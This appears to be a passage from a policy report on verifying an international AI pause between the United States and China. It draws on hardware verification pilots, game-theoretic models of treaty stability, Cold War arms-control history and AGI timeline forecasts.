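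Engineers have started to build some of these tools. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the hardware company Amodo, describes a pilot that combines network taps with recomputation on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Another company, Lucid Computing, has fitted monitoring equipment to racks of H100 servers. A government-funded team tries to defeat this equipment and publishes the results, including failures. In May 2026 a workshop on such methods drew over 100 researchers and engineers, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026).

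| Method | What exists | What is missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Satellites and intelligence | Governments use them now | Reliable detection of small sites |
| Inspections and cameras | Methods that inspectors could use now | Permission, and enough inspectors |
| Chip registry | A supply chain with few companies to watch | A full list of chips already sold |
| Power monitoring | A successful laboratory test | A test in a full data center |
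| Network taps and recomputation | A pilot on one rack; a design for the data center boundary | A computing facility that both countries trust |
| Proof of which model ran | A working prototype | Much cheaper proofs |
| FlexHEGs | Designs, and some security features in commercial chips | A device that can resist a government's attempts to tamper with it |

Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration of their boundary device in a few months. The demonstration would still be far from a system that two hostile governments would trust with their security.

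For now, a complete halt would be easier to verify than a partial limit. In *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, David (in Somerville) (2026) argues that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centers down and monitoring them with inspectors and satellites. With better tools, the data centers could run again for permitted work. The least intrusive methods are therefore the least ready. Until they improve, governments would have to give up a lot of useful AI to be sure that nobody was training a forbidden model.

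### When detecting a breach is enough

Most of these methods detect cheating but don't prevent it. Aarne and Petrie examine whether detection would be enough to sustain an agreement. They compare an agreement that relies on detection with one in which flexHEGs block forbidden work, and nobody can change the rules in the chips unless all or most of the participating governments approve.

In their model, keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each country. If one breaks it, the other responds by racing too. Winning the race is worth W, while losing and catastrophe are both worth 0. If p is the risk of catastrophe in a race and q is the chance that the first country to cheat wins a race that ends safely, the agreement holds when

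W × (1 − p) × q < 1.

| Value of winning (W) | Risk of catastrophe (p) | The agreement holds if the cheater's chance of winning (q) is below |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 | 5% | 70% |
| 1.5 | 10% | 74% |
| 2 | 10% | 56% |
| 2 | 33% | 75% |

If p is above 1 − 1/W, the agreement holds however large a head start the cheater gets. For W = 1.5, that means a risk above 33 percent. (Aarne and Petrie print this threshold as 1/W, which doesn't follow from their own formula.)

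Fast detection helps because it keeps q close to 50 percent. If inspectors notice a forbidden 90-day training run on day 10, the other government has 80 days to respond before the run ends, compared with 5 days if they notice on day 85.

Aarne and Petrie conclude that an agreement that only detects breaches would probably be more stable than one that builds the rules into the chips. Built-in rules make cheating harder, but a country that found a way around them would face a rival whose chips were still restricted, and might gain a large lead before the rival could remove its own restrictions. If the agreement relies on detection alone, the rival can start racing as soon as it detects a breach.

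The conclusion changes if a very short breach could be decisive, because detection would come too late and only built-in rules would help. In 2025, Aarne and Petrie considered it implausible that a cheater could succeed within hours, which is all the time nearly continuous monitoring would allow. Such monitoring does not exist yet, and with occasional inspections a cheater could have weeks. An agreement that relies on detection also leaves both countries with large numbers of unrestricted chips, so if it collapsed, the race could restart very quickly.

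The model probably makes agreements look somewhat too stable, because it treats defeat as no better than catastrophe. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that states would rather lose to other people than be destroyed by AI. With W at 1.5 and p at 10 percent, the cheater's chance of winning has to stay below 74 percent for the agreement to hold. If losing is worth 0.3, that limit falls to 68 percent.

The same formula shows why the leading country might refuse to sign. If W is 1.5 and the leader has an 80 percent chance of winning a race that ends safely, it gains by joining only if it thinks the risk of catastrophe is above about 17 percent. The trailing country could offer concessions to make the agreement worth more to the leader.

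## What the history of arms control shows

In 1946, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it faced the leading country's choice between cooperation and rivalry. It offered to give up its bombs if every other country agreed never to build any.

### An offer from the country in front

The financier Bernard Baruch presented the American plan to the United Nations in June 1946. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous atomic activity, from uranium mines to large reactors. Earlier that year, the Acheson-Lilienthal report had concluded that inspections alone could not control rival national programs, so the plan did not allow them. Baruch added that no country should be able to veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would dispose of its bombs once the system was working.

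The Soviet Union instead proposed that everyone destroy their bombs within three months and settle the controls later, and it insisted on keeping its veto. In December, ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan could not go ahead without Soviet consent. Stalin's scientists were already working on a bomb, which they tested in August 1949.

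Supporters of joint AI development can cite the plan as proof that a leading country may offer to share control, though supporters of competition can reply that the rival was building a bomb the whole time. The dispute over timing would probably recur in AI talks, because the leading country will want working inspections before it gives anything up, and the other country will not want inspectors while it is behind.

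### Three inspections or seven

By early 1963, Washington and Moscow had been discussing a ban on all nuclear tests for more than four years. They needed inspections because seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and the Americans asked for seven, as Daley (2026) recounts in *Proving the Negative*. Each government chose its number by deciding how much doubt it could accept, rather than taking it from a seismologist. They also disagreed about how inspectors would work.

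In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each could detect from outside the others' territory. The ban did not cover underground tests, and the United States and the Soviet Union went on to carry out more than a thousand of them.

People who doubt AI agreements can point out that the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty left out underground nuclear tests, which were the hardest to check, and that testing then moved underground. Supporters of restraint can answer that the treaty ended the fallout from American and Soviet tests in the atmosphere. An AI agreement could likewise limit giant data centers, which satellites can see, and leave research into better algorithms unrestricted.

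### Promises about nuclear and biological weapons

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, let five countries keep nuclear weapons for the time being, while the other members promised not to build any. In return, the five promised to work toward disarmament and to share civilian nuclear technology. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that civilian programs aren't used to make weapons, and it monitors more than 700 declared facilities. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* cites this work as a precedent for monitoring data centers. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Sam Altman of OpenAI have also pointed to the agency as a model, according to AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*.

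In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea left it in 2003. Nobody knows how much the treaty limited the spread of nuclear weapons, because many countries that could have built a bomb were American allies and relied on American weapons instead. Iraq was a member and still hid much of its nuclear program until it lost the Gulf War in 1991.

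The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a poor model for an AI deal between the United States and China, since both were among the five countries that kept their nuclear weapons. It is a better model for the next step, when the two would have to persuade everyone else to stay below the limit.

The Biological Weapons Convention is a better precedent for people who expect China to cheat. It took effect in 1975 and bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. A government that suspects another of violating it can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused government may hold a veto.

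The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and then greatly expanded its secret biological weapons program. Tens of thousands of people worked in it, many at institutes disguised as civilian research centers. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and the government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the program only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the program in 1992.

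The Soviet biological weapons program shows how long a large country can cheat when nobody has the right to inspect it, but it is weaker evidence about agreements that include inspections. Governments tried for years to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention and gave up in 2001. Daley attributes the failure partly to disputes over commercial secrets, defensive research and export controls, and partly to the technology. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, so inspectors would have had to examine ordinary companies closely.

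Governments may also leave their inspection rights unused. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspected site, but Baker and colleagues report that nobody has ever carried one out. The draft treaty on superintelligence depends on similar inspections.

### Inspectors at the factory gate

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 is the best security precedent for supporters of restraint. The United States and the Soviet Union gave up all their land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers, and had destroyed almost 2,700 by 1991. Many of these missiles were on launchers that could move at night and escape satellites, so each country had to let the other's inspectors in.

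The Reagan administration at first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere". Moscow refused, and American officials later realized that they could not accept their own proposal, because Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth technology, radar and industrial processes. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) describes how the negotiators solved the problem. In the second round of talks, the Americans asked to monitor only one Soviet missile factory, where a sensor at the gate would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted missiles made there. Soviet leaders, meanwhile, concluded that their generals had resisted inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence.

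START I, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991, limited long-range nuclear forces and led to hundreds of on-site inspections in its first few years. Following such agreements, the draft treaty on superintelligence allows certain work only at declared sites. It also borrows their promise not to interfere with the other side's satellites and other national technical means of verification.

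Both treaties came as the Cold War was ending, when the Soviet Union badly needed to spend less on weapons. The same negotiators might have achieved much less ten years earlier. The INF Treaty lasted 31 years. According to HCSS (2024), a Dutch research center, the United States withdrew from it in 2019 after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile, and left the Open Skies Treaty on surveillance flights in 2020.

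### A ban on profitable chemicals

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 shows that governments can also phase out something useful and profitable. It limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, including the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) that companies once put in refrigerators and spray cans. Governments report their own production and trade, and restrict trade in the chemicals with countries outside the agreement. Richer members help poorer ones pay for substitutes. Every country has joined, and together they have eliminated about 99 percent of the controlled chemicals.

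Scientists can check the reports against measurements of the air. In 2018 one team announced that emissions of a banned CFC had been rising since about 2012. Another team traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell soon afterward.

Secretly making CFCs earns a company some money but gives its country no power over a rival. The ozone layer also thins slowly enough that taking six years to catch a cheater was acceptable, whereas a forbidden training run could be over in 90 days. The Montreal Protocol is therefore a better precedent for limiting an AI product that everybody considers harmful than for limiting the race to superintelligence.

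### What is left in 2026

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired on February 5, 2026. It had capped each country at 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, according to NTD's *US–Russia New START Treaty Expires, Ending Binding Limits on Strategic Nuclear Arms* (2026). Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed. In 2023 Russia suspended its participation in the treaty's transparency measures, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*.

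Even then, Russia seems to have stayed near the limits. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* quotes an assessment that Russia may have exceeded the warhead cap by "a small number" during parts of 2024. In September 2025 the Kremlin offered to keep to the caps for another year without verification. Trump told a reporter that this "sounds like a good idea to me" but apparently did not answer before the deadline. He later rejected the offer, and no negotiations on a replacement have begun, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026).

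The Non-Proliferation Treaty remains in force, but its members ended their review conference in May without agreeing on a final document. It was the third such failure in a row, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks*. American insistence on mentioning Iran's nuclear program apparently caused this one, as the Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026) reports.

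Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen on November 19 and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They announced no steps toward limiting their arsenals, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

The current climate is poor for a new treaty on AI. Perry World House (2026), a policy center at the University of Pennsylvania, doubts that anyone can adapt the Cold War model to three major nuclear powers. But bitter rivals did observe some limit on their most powerful weapons for most of the 54 years after 1972.

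### Why arms control is rare

Two countries in an arms race would both save money by agreeing to stop, yet they seldom do. Coe and Vaynman think the usual explanation, that each fears the other will cheat in secret, is incomplete because a country could remove that fear by letting inspectors go wherever they liked. They argue that governments refuse to do this because an inspector looking for forbidden weapons will also see weaknesses that an enemy could exploit.

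In their model, one country may arm in secret while another watches it. Leaving out the discount for future benefits, the first country will keep an agreement if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k.

Here λ is the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds within one period, and τ is the chance that monitoring catches an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is the benefit a cheater loses if the agreement ends, G is what it gains from the new weapons compared with being caught and punished, and k is the cost of making them.

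The faster a country can arm, the more closely its rival has to watch it. Suppose S is 10, G is 50 and k is 1. If a secret attempt has a 10 percent chance of success in each period, monitoring has to catch at least 33 percent of the unfinished attempts. If the chance is 20 percent, monitoring has to catch at least 88 percent.

In the model, monitoring also has an upper limit. If inspectors learn too much about a country's defenses, the other side may prefer to use that knowledge in a war or an arms race. Suppose this happens once inspections catch 60 percent of attempts. An agreement is then possible in the slower case, with detection between 33 and 60 percent, but impossible in the faster one.

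If inspections revealed nothing except compliance, there would be no upper limit, and the model implies that an agreement would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. This is a strong reason to develop AI inspections that don't reveal secrets, and a writer in Lawfare suggests using cryptography to do so.

Coe and Vaynman support the theory with evidence from three periods:

- **Between the world wars:** The great powers limited battleships, which took years to build and were hard to hide, so spies and newspapers could keep count. They reached no agreement on aircraft or armies, because civilian factories and reservists could quickly turn to war. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would expose how few supplies it had, which one minister called the "bareness of the cupboard".
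- **The Cold War:** A proposed freeze on nuclear missiles failed in 1964. Similar talks succeeded in 1972, after satellites had made it possible to count missile silos from space. The INF Treaty followed once negotiators found a form of inspection that exposed less.
- **Iraq after the Gulf War:** Saddam Hussein had suspended his weapons programs by 1996, but he kept obstructing inspectors. The office that had hidden the weapons also guarded his life, and the CIA had placed agents among the inspectors while Washington was trying to overthrow him. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

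The documents from these periods show that officials worried about what inspectors would see. It is less clear how many other failures this fear explains. The arms races in the study account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries, but that figure doesn't show how much of the spending a better form of inspection would have prevented.

The theory explains New START poorly. Both governments had accepted its inspections for years. Perry World House attributes the failure to extend the treaty largely to Russia's war in Ukraine and American concern about China's nuclear buildup.

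How thorough inspections are also seems to depend on who is negotiating. *Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) scored the verification rules of 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100. It gave the most weight to the number of checks and how much access inspectors have, and somewhat less to whether inspections are automatic and how much of a weapon's life they cover.

| Agreement | Members | Verification score |
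| --- | --- | --- |
| START I | United States and Soviet Union | 59 |
| New START | United States and Russia | 57 |
| INF Treaty | United States and Soviet Union | 54 |
| Iran nuclear deal of 2015 | Iran and six major powers | 49 |
| Open Skies Treaty | More than 30 countries | 36 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Most of the world | 19 |
| Seabed Treaty | Dozens of countries | 14 |

Agreements on more dangerous weapons scored about 14 points higher on average, but with many exceptions. The scores came from a two-day research event, so small differences mean little. Wan and colleagues think the superpowers accepted strict checks because both had the power and the motive to demand them. If so, that would favor a deal between two countries over a global one. The Iran deal does not fit this explanation, since Iran was much weaker than the countries it negotiated with and was the only one inspected.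 The United States abandoned that deal in 2018, which also shows that thorough checks do not make a deal last.

### Why better monitoring may not bring agreement

Daley applies this history to a modest AI agreement. The United States and China would each declare in advance any training run above a certain size and let the other monitor it. Neither would have to stop training. A joint technical body would compare companies' records with lists of chips and ask for access if something looked wrong. Both governments might want this if neither expected a small lead to last, because each would have warning of what the other was building.

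Daley draws three warnings from arms control and thinks they reinforce one another. One is that the evidence that proves compliance can also reveal secrets, as Coe and Vaynman argue. A data center's records, for example, might show how fast a country can bring its chips into use, where its bottlenecks are, and which buildings are used for intelligence work.

Better AI analysis makes it riskier to share records for verification. An AI that can detect a forbidden training run can also infer sensitive information from data that seems harmless, for example by combining the times of chip failures with power use and job advertisements. A government would also have to worry about what its rival could learn from the same records in ten years, using better AI.

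Daley's third warning is that politicians decide how much verification is enough. During the test ban debate, experts knew that a country could muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large cavity, but nobody was sure how well this would work or whether other evidence would reveal the test. Opponents of the ban assumed the method would work well, while supporters stressed how hard it would be to carry out.

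Suppose China removes details from its data center records to protect military secrets. American analysts are then less sure China is complying, and senators who oppose the agreement say nobody should trust it. To win them over, the White House asks for fuller records, which makes Chinese officials more afraid of spying. Daley expects faster progress in AI to speed up this cycle.

Daley has not tested the claim, and the INF talks show that negotiators can sometimes escape such a cycle by asking for less. Daley proposes similar remedies. A country under inspection should be able to check exactly what the inspectors collected and kept. The two sides should also jointly test ways of cheating before they negotiate, so that opponents find it harder to raise a new technical doubt each time agreement is near. An international group of scientists did this kind of work for the later treaty banning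 all nuclear tests, but the work took two decades.

### Checks at home and checks between rivals

The nuclear policy analyst Ankit Panda thinks people who draw on nuclear history often confuse two kinds of verification. *Trust, but P(verify)* (2026), which he wrote with James McKeon, separates the safeguards that apply within a country from the checks that rivals make on one another.

The IAEA does domestic verification. It tries to detect promptly when nuclear material that could be used in a weapon has left a civilian program. The equivalent for AI would be an agency that checked whether a company was using a commercial data center for a forbidden training run. Arms control verification checks whether another government is keeping its side of a bargain, and its rules differ in every treaty. Under the INF Treaty, inspectors were stationed at factory gates, while the network that detects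 nuclear tests works entirely from a distance.

Even if an American regulator audited every AI laboratory in the country, the audits would not reassure the Chinese government unless it trusted the regulator. Domestic safeguards could still make a later treaty easier to verify, because inspectors would have records to examine.

Panda and McKeon also argue that politics has been a bigger obstacle to nuclear verification than technology, and expect the same for AI. The Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that supports AI treaties, by contrast credits the success of non-proliferation largely to technology, arguing that rivals could trust each other's promises only after they learned to check them.

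Technology seems to have limited which arms agreements governments could make, but they still had to want one. Satellites made the 1972 missile limits possible, when a similar proposal had failed eight years earlier. New START ended despite its tested methods and experienced inspectors. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* also puts willingness first, arguing that enforcement methods do not matter until both sides are open to a deal.

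Panda and McKeon still want engineers to prepare now, before a political opening appears. In 1988, American and Soviet scientists jointly measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites, and Panda and McKeon propose an exchange among AI verification experts.

### Where AI differs from nuclear weapons

Nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that any trained expert can repeat. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that AI has nothing comparable for predicting whether a model will cause harm. In the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, Muhammad Amir argues that nuclear history offers AI a good model for red lines and crisis channels but not for enforcement, because data, algorithms, chips and talent are spread across the world economy.

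That is convincing about models and algorithms, but less so about the largest training runs. A site with tens of thousands of chips is closer to a missile silo than to a fermenter, because it is big, immobile and uses a lot of electricity. But a silo has one purpose, while the same chips can train a forbidden model or run office software. Daley adds that AI models can gain abilities by reasoning for longer, without a new training run. A cap could therefore push work into areas it does not cover, just as the great powers kept building aircraft after they limited battleships.

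AI is also far more useful to civilians than a nuclear missile. AI Frontiers considers the nuclear analogy flawed mainly because AI is a general-purpose technology. Coe and Vaynman describe a similar problem from the 1920s. The great powers could have made limits on armies and air forces easy to check by banning all motor vehicles and aircraft factories, including civilian ones, but the economic loss would have been too great. Shutting down every AI data center would meet the same objection. CFCs were useful too, but companies had substitutes for them, which don't exist for general-purpose AI.

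Private ownership makes AI harder to control by treaty in some ways and easier in others. The superpowers owned their missiles and could order them destroyed, whereas much of AI belongs to companies with shareholders, customers and trade secrets. But Perry World House thinks people exaggerate this obstacle, because commercial testing methods and standards are already partly public. Coe and Vaynman's theory also suggests that civilian sites are easier to open to inspectors, as long as they contain few military secrets. The Iran deal allowed close monitoring of reactors and enrichment plants but not of military bases. This advantage will shrink as armies and intelligence agencies move more of their work into commercial data centers.

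Perry World House also thinks people exaggerate how much rapid change matters. Armed forces absorb new technology slowly, so an agreement on military AI could stay relevant for years. That is reasonable for rules about how armies use AI in nuclear command, which is the center's subject. The argument is weaker if the danger comes from a new model inside a laboratory, before any army has adopted it. Battleships took years to build, which gave spies time to notice them. The INF talks took seven years, and AI companies release several generations of models in that time.

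Parity may be the largest difference between nuclear arms control and AI arms control. Daley notes that some nuclear agreements depended on each side accepting that it was vulnerable and that neither would get far ahead. If a country thinks AI could give it a lasting monopoly on power, it has much less reason to accept parity.

China's position on nuclear weapons shows how hard it is to negotiate limits when one side is much weaker. It has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each, according to Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026). For years Beijing refused to discuss limits until the other two had made deep cuts. Trump told Fox News in November that China would stop building if the United States gave up 2,000 weapons, which he called "a hard thing" to do. Xi did not repeat the old condition in Shenzhen,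 a small sign that China's position might be softening. The United States is also far ahead in AI chips, and China could make a similar demand there.

Countries can accept unequal limits, at least for a while. The naval treaty of 1922 allowed Japan only three tons of battleships for every five allowed to Britain and to the United States. Japan accepted this for more than a decade, then left the treaty in the 1930s and built warships without its limits.

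### How the choice of cases affects the lesson

Supporters of AI agreements tend to cite START and the INF Treaty, while skeptics can cite the Biological Weapons Convention. Both sides draw on a few famous treaties, mostly between Washington and Moscow. A study of a wider range of cases, described in War on the Rocks, found that arms control can succeed whether relations are tense or good. It also found that people often misunderstand the effects of violations. For example, Russia seems to have stayed at or near New START's limits even after it stopped taking part in the treaty's verification.

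Historians also know more about some outcomes than others. They know about the Soviet biological weapons program because scientists defected and the government collapsed. If another country cheated and kept it secret, historians may still count the treaty it broke as a success. But nobody can know how many weapons countries would have built without an agreement, so historians may also give too little credit to a treaty that worked.

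The best-documented agreements limited weapons that already existed in large numbers and that both superpowers knew to be highly destructive. An agreement on superintelligence would have to stop something nobody has yet built. The Baruch Plan, which tried to prevent a nuclear arms race before it began, is a closer precedent than START, and it failed. One failure in the first year after a world war is too little evidence to predict what two governments would do about AI. The later successes do not make up for that lack of evidence, because the superpowers agreed to them only after building thousands of bombs.

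## How much time there is, and which side that favors

The INF talks took seven years, and some forecasters now expect AI to take over AI research in 2027. People who doubt agreements can argue from this that diplomats will never finish in time, so the United States should concentrate on staying ahead, while those who fear losing control of AI can argue that governments have to agree now because they won't get a later chance.

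In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) call it "incredibly urgent" to pause or greatly slow frontier AI, ideally with an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. The think tank IFP wants Washington to keep both options open. It would extend the American lead, which it puts at about eight months, to gain time and bargaining power, while building the tools to verify compliance with an agreement. It does not think the risks justify slowing AI research yet. Amodei's main objection to a pause, that authoritarian states would build AI first, would apply even if there were decades to spare.

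### How soon advanced AI might arrive

Forecasts differ partly because they concern different milestones. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, expects AGI in 2028 or perhaps 2029, according to 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l’arrivée de l’AGI dès 2028* (2026). Kanchwala reports in *'It's Soon'* that Hassabis uses "AGI" to mean human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities.

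Shane Legg, another co-founder, uses a lower bar. His "minimal AGI" can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do, while "full AGI" can also match exceptional achievements such as a new scientific theory. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reports that he expected full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI. In November 2026 he raised the odds of minimal AGI before 2028 to a provisional 65 percent, according to Digg.

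The AI Futures Project forecasts two milestones. A Superhuman AI Researcher is good enough that a company would rather fire all its human researchers than stop using it. Top-Expert-Dominating AI, or TED-AI, beats the best human experts at almost every task.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hassabis | AGI | 2028 or 2029 |
| Legg | Minimal AGI | 65% chance before 2028 |
| AI Futures Project | Superhuman AI Researcher | Probably in 2027 |
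| AI Futures Project | TED-AI | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| METR, cited by IFP | AI does over 99% of AI research and development tasks | By 2032 |

In April 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an Automated Coder, an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human programmers, from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) changed little in August. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, then estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI caused roughly 80 percent of the speedup.

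Lifland and colleagues convert this into a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. Less than three months earlier, the chance of an acceleration that large by November was under 4 percent in even their most aggressive model. When they keep only the model runs that match the 1.7-fold acceleration, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher is February 2027. Simpler extrapolations give dates between July 2027 and mid-2028.

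The forecast shifted this much because of one report, so it could shift back. METR would not be surprised if the true speedup were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3, and Lifland and colleagues warn that they published quickly and may have made modeling errors. IFP notes that, as of August, Epoch AI's tests showed no recent acceleration in AI abilities. IFP also says fully automated research might only keep progress at its current pace, because computing power is limited and each discovery may be harder than the last.

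The AI Futures Project also assumes that nobody deliberately slows down. Its dates are therefore estimates of how long governments have to begin a pause, and a successful agreement would delay the later milestones.

### How long treaties and inspections take

Willing governments can reach a limited agreement quickly. Negotiators in Moscow finished the 1963 nuclear test ban treaty in less than two weeks once it no longer had to cover underground tests, though they were building on years of earlier talks.

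Verification tools may take longer. Harack and colleagues thought five years of effort would be necessary to verify limits on computing. If that work began in January 2027, it would end in 2032, after every date in the table except possibly METR's. More money might shorten the wait. IFP writes that barely 50 people in the world work on technical verification of AI, and estimates that an ideal cluster for testing prototypes might cost tens of millions of dollars. The largest AI companies spend vastly more than that on data centers.

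If governments want a deal before the tools are ready, IFP expects them to rely heavily on spies and on intrusive measures such as shutting down data centers. Short timelines are therefore a bigger obstacle to a finely tuned agreement than to an agreement of any kind.

Domestic rules would probably gain little time for negotiations. Even the 60-day waiting period that Gould and Bostock modeled adds only about four months.

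### How a pause loses its safety margin

Even an agreement signed in time could become harder to keep with each month that passes. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a pause in which two countries stop making their AI more capable but continue safety research. The leader has more computing power and is six months ahead, and either country might secretly resume capability work.

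The follower can advance by doing its own research and by learning from the leader, for example by copying methods or distilling models. Gan calls this kind of learning "diffusion". In the model, diffusion closes about a tenth of the gap each month, so the follower gains a lot from it when far behind and almost nothing when it has nearly caught up.

Catching a leader that has halted takes longer than the length of its lead, because the follower gains less from diffusion as the gap closes. Suppose the gap is 100 units and the follower gains 17 in the first month, 13 of them through diffusion. If the leader also advanced 17 units a month, it would stay six months ahead. If the leader halts, the follower's monthly gain falls to about 10 units when half the gap is closed and to between 3 and 4 at the end, so catching up takes 12 months.

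In a simplified version with constant research speed, the ratio of catch-up time to the original lead is

(1 + u) × ln(1 + u) / u,

where u is the follower's initial progress from diffusion divided by its progress from its own research. If u is 3.9, the ratio is 2. If there is no diffusion, the ratio is 1 and a six-month lead gives only six months of protection. The 12-month figure is an assumption that Gan took, along with the six-month lead, from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Gan then calculated how much diffusion the two figures imply, which was 81 percent of the follower's initial progress.

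The response window is the time a country has to act after its rival secretly restarts its AI program during a pause. For the leader, Gan defines it as the time the follower needs to catch up minus the time the leader needs to restart its own program. The window shrinks during the pause because both countries keep adding chips. In the main example, compute doubles every six months. A follower that cheats on the first day needs 12 months to catch up, but one that waits two years has 16 times as much compute and needs only 5.74 months, even though the visible gap between the two countries' models is the same in both cases.

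An inspection system that was good enough at the start can therefore become too slow. Inspectors who take ten months to find a secret program have two months to spare if it begins on the first day of the pause. If it begins a year into the pause, the follower overtakes the leader after 8.61 months, before the inspectors find the program.

### How much monitoring the two countries would pay for

Gan assigns each country a value for each possible outcome:

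- 3.2 if it cheats and its rival does not respond in time.
- 2.5 if both keep the pause.
- 1.0 if both race.
- 0.6 if it waits while its rival advances.

If inspectors catch a cheater in time, the other country restarts and both race. A 32 percent chance of being caught in time is just enough to deter cheating, because cheating is then worth 0.68 × 3.2 + 0.32 × 1.0, or about 2.5, the same as keeping the agreement.

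Neither country will pay more for monitoring than the 1.5 it gains by pausing instead of racing. At the assumed price, 1.5 buys monitoring that takes an average of 18 months to discover a secret program. The chance of discovering one within w months is 1 − e^(−w/18), which reaches 32 percent when w is 6.89. The agreement can therefore hold only while the response window is at least 6.89 months.

| Months into the pause | Response window, in months | Gain over racing, after paying for monitoring |
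| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | −0.30 |

The window falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, the burden of the monitoring needed to deter cheating outweighs the benefit of the pause, and both countries would rather race. Plan A's second pause is supposed to last five years, more than three times as long as 18.9 months.

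Even before month 18.9, the monitoring in this example would worry most governments. A 32 percent chance of detection makes cheating unattractive on average, but a country that cheated would still go undetected 68 percent of the time. Even on the first day, a government that insisted on a 90 percent chance of detection would need, by Gan's formula, about three and a half times as much monitoring as either country is willing to pay for.

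### What moves the date

The numbers are illustrative, and Gan says there is no evidence to guide the values placed on survival and strategic control. The paper is more useful for showing what affects how long an agreement would last.

| Change to the main example | Agreement can hold until |
| --- | --- |
| No change | Month 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | Month 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never starts |
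| The leader needs two months to restart | Month 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | Month 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | Month 25.5 |
| Unrestrained AI development takes twice as long | Month 19.1 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never starts |

Compute growth and the cost of monitoring make the most difference. The figure for cheaper monitoring may be too low, because the model stops applying after month 31.8 of the example's 36-month pause. After that point, the leader would restart on schedule before a cheater could catch up.

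A pause is more valuable if the follower does as much safety research as the leader. Gan's simulation suggests that this lowers the risk of catastrophe by about a third. Both countries then have more to lose from cheating and are willing to pay for more monitoring. The benefit disappears if checking the safety research raises the price of monitoring by more than 27 percent.

A follower six months behind, with as much compute as the leader, would catch up in only 4.4 months because its research does not slow as the gap closes. No agreement could start at the original cost of monitoring. Halving that cost would make one possible, but by Gan's formula it would last only about five months.

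China is probably between this follower and the one in the main example. Gan's original follower does as much research as 1.7 percent of the leader's compute would allow, while IFP estimates that China has access to about a tenth as much compute as the United States. In the closest variants of the model, an agreement can hold until month 8.0 if the follower has about 7 percent of the leader's compute, and until month 2.5 if it has about 18 percent. These dates are as uncertain as the original one, but they suggest that 18.9 months is optimistic for the actual rivalry.

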